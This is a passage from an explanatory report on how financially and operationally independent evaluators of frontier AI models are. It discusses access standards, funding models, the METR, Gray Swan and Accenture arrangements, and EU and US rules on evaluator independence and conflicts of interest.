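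As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard for access, an evaluator must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally should also be able to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to follow up a surprising result with further tests, and enough time to work thoroughly. These conditions respond to evaluators' complaints about restricted access and very short deadlines.

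SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them. Its report lists the versions it received and when it had them. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something important, it has to say so in the report.

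Dave and colleagues note that AEF-1's financial rules cover recusal and payment that depends on the result. The recusal rule applies to anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family member does. Because the rule is limited to direct equity, it leaves out shares held through an investment fund. That exception is reasonable for an ordinary pension, since many people own such funds without choosing the companies in them, but it is harder to defend for a fund with a large stake in one AI company.

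The third group of conditions, analytic autonomy, requires the evaluator to decide the scope of the work, its methods and how to present the results. This is the hardest condition to apply to a co-developed benchmark, because the developer's staff have usually helped with the scope or methods. One reasonable reading is that the partners can design the benchmark together, but the evaluator must make the final decisions on tasks and scoring, and must then run and report the test alone. Under that reading, an evaluator that used a harness it had no power to change would not meet the condition.

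AEF-1 also requires transparent methods and results, with exceptions for sensitive material. SecureBio publishes its scores and the tests, frameworks, tools and settings it used, but withholds anything that could help somebody cause harm. It decides what to withhold by using a published set of refusal topics or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. The developer does not make this decision, which is essential because it could otherwise hide an embarrassing result by calling it too dangerous to publish.

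AEF-1 suits a single assessment better than a long partnership. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be judged. An organisation can meet every condition when evaluating one model and be refused access to the next. AEF-1 can therefore certify the terms of one assessment, but not whether the evaluator could withstand the consequences of an unwelcome report.

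### METR's refusal of payment, and the alternatives

METR's rule on developers' money is stricter than SecureBio's. METR runs on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI systems, including capability evaluations and reviews of developers' own risk assessments. A small part of its income comes from a technical contract with the European AI Office, a regulator.

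The ban on employees' donations matters because staff at a successful AI company can become very rich from its shares. An evaluator that refused the company's money but accepted its employees' donations would still depend on the company's success.

METR does accept free use of developers' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens". Free use of several companies' models could easily be worth more to an evaluator than a large grant, since Epoch AI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems used more than $220,000 of computing. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect much of its work.

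In classifying who controls an evaluation, Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, because the giver cannot withdraw it at will. They count a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that reasoning, METR's ability to pay its staff is secure, but its ability to run its tests is less so. If a developer ended the arrangement, METR could buy tokens for public models with its donors' money, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

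*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite view on pay. It argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. There is a good practical case for paying evaluators, since developers create the need for the tests and can afford them, whereas donors can lose interest. An evaluator that works for free also makes it harder for competitors without donors to charge a realistic price. But established industries are a mixed example, since credit-rating agencies were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

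A shared fund would let developers pay without choosing who receives the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable support as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that frontier companies pool their resources in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry association, would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the initial money. This could happen quickly because it needs no law, but it would give the Forum a central role in a fund meant to protect evaluators from its members.

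Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that neither companies nor evaluators would help govern. A law would make companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale, and an administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting their plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. If several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.

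The proposal borrows from the United States' system for overseeing company auditors, which companies must fund by law, and from the fees drug companies pay for government reviews of their products. It also gives an example of a voluntary fund. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Such a fund protects an evaluator's current work, but its future work is protected only if the company has a continuing duty to pay.

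For capability benchmarks, a shared fund would also let companies pay for a test that none of them owned and all could access equally. But they would have less reason to contribute ideas and staff time, because rivals would benefit just as much. Someone would also have to choose which abilities to benchmark, and that person could introduce the bias in task selection that the fund was meant to remove.

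### Two partnerships from 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has tried to keep its ratings separate from its commercial work. It says it funds its public ratings itself and keeps editorial control over them. At the same time, it is building 12 tests with Nvidia, a chip maker that also releases AI models. Nvidia's models rated poorly on some of Gray Swan's measures.

The poor ratings are some evidence of Gray Swan's independence, as the unflattering reports on Claude are of Andon Labs'. A company eager to please its partner could have dropped or delayed those measures. Self-funding is less reassuring if developers supply much of Gray Swan's revenue, and knowing their share of it would be more useful than the statement that no company sponsors the ratings.

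If Gray Swan later used any of the 12 joint tests in its public ratings, Nvidia would have helped design tests on which it competes with other developers. Editorial control over the final wording would not correct a slant in the tasks. Gray Swan could address this by labelling the joint tests, giving other developers the same access, and publishing the ranking with and without them.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a venture with the consulting company Accenture that follows from Anthropic's promise to embed independent evaluators among its own staff. Kalkar and colleagues describe the result as a full-service evaluation practice. By October 13, Reuters was reporting that behind the industry's call for independent reviews was a dispute over how much would become public. Anthropic issued an update on independent evaluators two days later.

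Kalkar and colleagues criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague, and it is, because it does not establish who decides what is enough. If Anthropic decides, it can refuse an evaluator's request for more records. A written list of access rights and an arbitrator would allow the evaluator to make that request as a claim under the contract.

Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it can afford to lose the contract, which a start-up could not. But consulting companies earn money by helping businesses adopt new technology, including AI, and good relations with a leading developer may be worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation work. Its independence would therefore depend on more than the terms of the evaluation contract.

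*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such contracts cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for the evaluators. Rules on sensitive information could restrict taking copies off the premises and determine who stores, reviews or deletes the evaluators' notes. A third party could hold the notes in escrow, which would prevent the developer from destroying the evidence and the evaluator from leaking it during a dispute over publication.

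Vetting evaluators and escorting them around the building makes a review slower and more expensive, and the contract may not provide for every kind of access they will need. Embedding evaluators also increases the risk that they grow too close to the developer's staff. Rotating them reduces this familiarity but means regularly replacing those who understand the company best.

### Whether a benchmark partner would count as independent in law

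The main rules use different words for independence, and none was written for co-developed benchmarks. The table shows the rules as of autumn 2026. Its entries on American laws follow Kalkar and colleagues' survey.

| Rule | What it requires of the evaluator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and freedom from its control over conclusions | Published July 2025; voluntary |
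| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Enacted July 2026; annual audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | Enacted September 2026; registration by 2029 |
| California SB 813 | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Enacted September 2026; designation by 2028, with no duty on developers to use it |
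| Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges | Announced September 2026; voluntary |

Dave and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

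A benchmark partner would have trouble with the code's test of dependence. Andon Labs, whose main customers are reportedly AI laboratories, would struggle to claim financial independence from one of the largest. Epoch AI's income is more varied, so its independence from OpenAI would depend on how much of that income came from FrontierMath. METR easily passes the financial part of the test. Its free tokens might still count as operational dependence under a very strict reading, but regulators are unlikely to adopt that reading because it would disqualify nearly everyone who tests unreleased models.

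Illinois's phrase "financially independent" raises a similar question. If it excluded anyone who receives a fee from the developer, the developer could not pay its own auditor, and the law would need another source of money. A more workable reading would require only that the auditor own no shares in the developer and earn no significant income from it beyond the audit fee. Under that reading, a partner that a developer had paid to build a benchmark might not qualify to audit that developer. The requirement refers to frontier companies in general, so if taken literally, it might also bar an evaluator that sells benchmarks to OpenAI from auditing Anthropic.

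SB 315 also covers only the largest frontier developers, and its audits concern catastrophic risk. A vending simulation or a set of mathematics problems would be part of an audit only if the auditor or the developer used it as evidence about a dangerous ability. This is plausible for Vending-Bench, whose creators were partly worried about AI systems that can acquire money. But a developer can put a Vending-Bench score in a launch announcement without any auditor reviewing it.

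AB 1405 would put auditors on a register that the state and customers could see. A benchmark partner that also sold audits might have to register, but its entry would not show whether it had built a test with the company it was auditing. SB 813 goes further by requiring California's Government Operations Agency to be satisfied that an organisation is independent before designating it. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each designation to particular kinds of work, so that an organisation approved to test classroom tutors could not claim to be approved to test hacking ability. Limiting designations by customer would also suit benchmark partners, which may be independent of some developers but not others.

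The companies' promises are clearer about access than about independence. Employee-like access lets an evaluator examine more, but employees are normally the people a company controls most. A benchmark partner could qualify under these promises simply because the developer chose it. Until the contracts are public, the word "independent" describes what the companies intend.

Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five approved evaluators, and companies that pass an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft would replace some state laws and protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. That protection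 would make it safer to publish unfavourable results about a rich company, but it would also remove a penalty for careless work. This matters because evaluators have already connected hacking tests to the internet by mistake.

A slanted benchmark could go undetected under all of these rules, even with an independent auditor. Adan and colleagues use the term "execution without design" for an organisation that runs tests made by somebody else. An auditor with no ties to a developer could run the test correctly and report an accurate score on a benchmark that the developer helped design and that favoured its model. Legal independence applies to whoever runs the test, so an audit report should also name the people who designed it.

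### Advising a developer and auditing it

Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. They take the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids American financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. One concern is that a firm earning $100,000 from a developer for testing and $2 million for advice will consider the risk of losing the $2 million before it publishes a harsh report. An evaluator that sells repair work also judges its own work, because a model that still fails after the repairs is evidence that they were poor.

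Building a benchmark with a developer is similar to advising it. The evaluator may earn more from the joint project than from any later test, and it will find it awkward to say publicly that the benchmark was badly designed. Its reports also help the developer improve the model, as Andon Labs' findings apparently did in a small way for Claude Opus 4.8. If a ban on advice did not cover benchmark work, the two parties could easily rewrite a consulting contract as a benchmark contract.

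One objection to a strict ban on conflicts of interest is that there are too few qualified evaluators to turn any away. Kalkar and colleagues themselves acknowledge the shortage, and they add that evaluation teams will need interviewers, statisticians and experts in each field where people use AI. The people who best understand a benchmark are often those who built it. A strict ban could hand audits to firms that have no financial conflicts but know little about testing models, and those firms might miss more problems than a conflicted expert would hide.

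How much the shortage matters depends on the scope of the ban. For example, there might be five qualified evaluators and five developers, with each evaluator advising a different developer. If any advisory work disqualified an evaluator from all auditing, no one could audit. If it disqualified the evaluator only from auditing its own clients, each developer would have four auditors to choose from. Under this narrower ban, if each evaluator advised three developers, with the work spread evenly, each developer would have only two eligible auditors, and rotating between them would do little to prevent familiarity.

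A ban limited to the evaluator's own clients, with a waiting period after the advice ends, therefore seems workable as long as not every evaluator works for every company. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves some time to train people. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their shared fund for training and new organisations, and would let several specialists work together under one that takes responsibility. A benchmark's creators could then explain its tasks and known faults to an auditor without signing the audit's conclusions.

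No law requires an audit of ordinary capability benchmarks, but the partnership contract could set out the same division of work. The partner would build the test with the developer, and a second evaluator, paid a fee fixed in advance, would run the launch comparison and publish it. This would cost more and might delay an announcement by a few weeks. Cost would be a fair reason for a developer to refuse this for a small test of code style, but a much weaker one for a score it intended to put at the top of its launch table.
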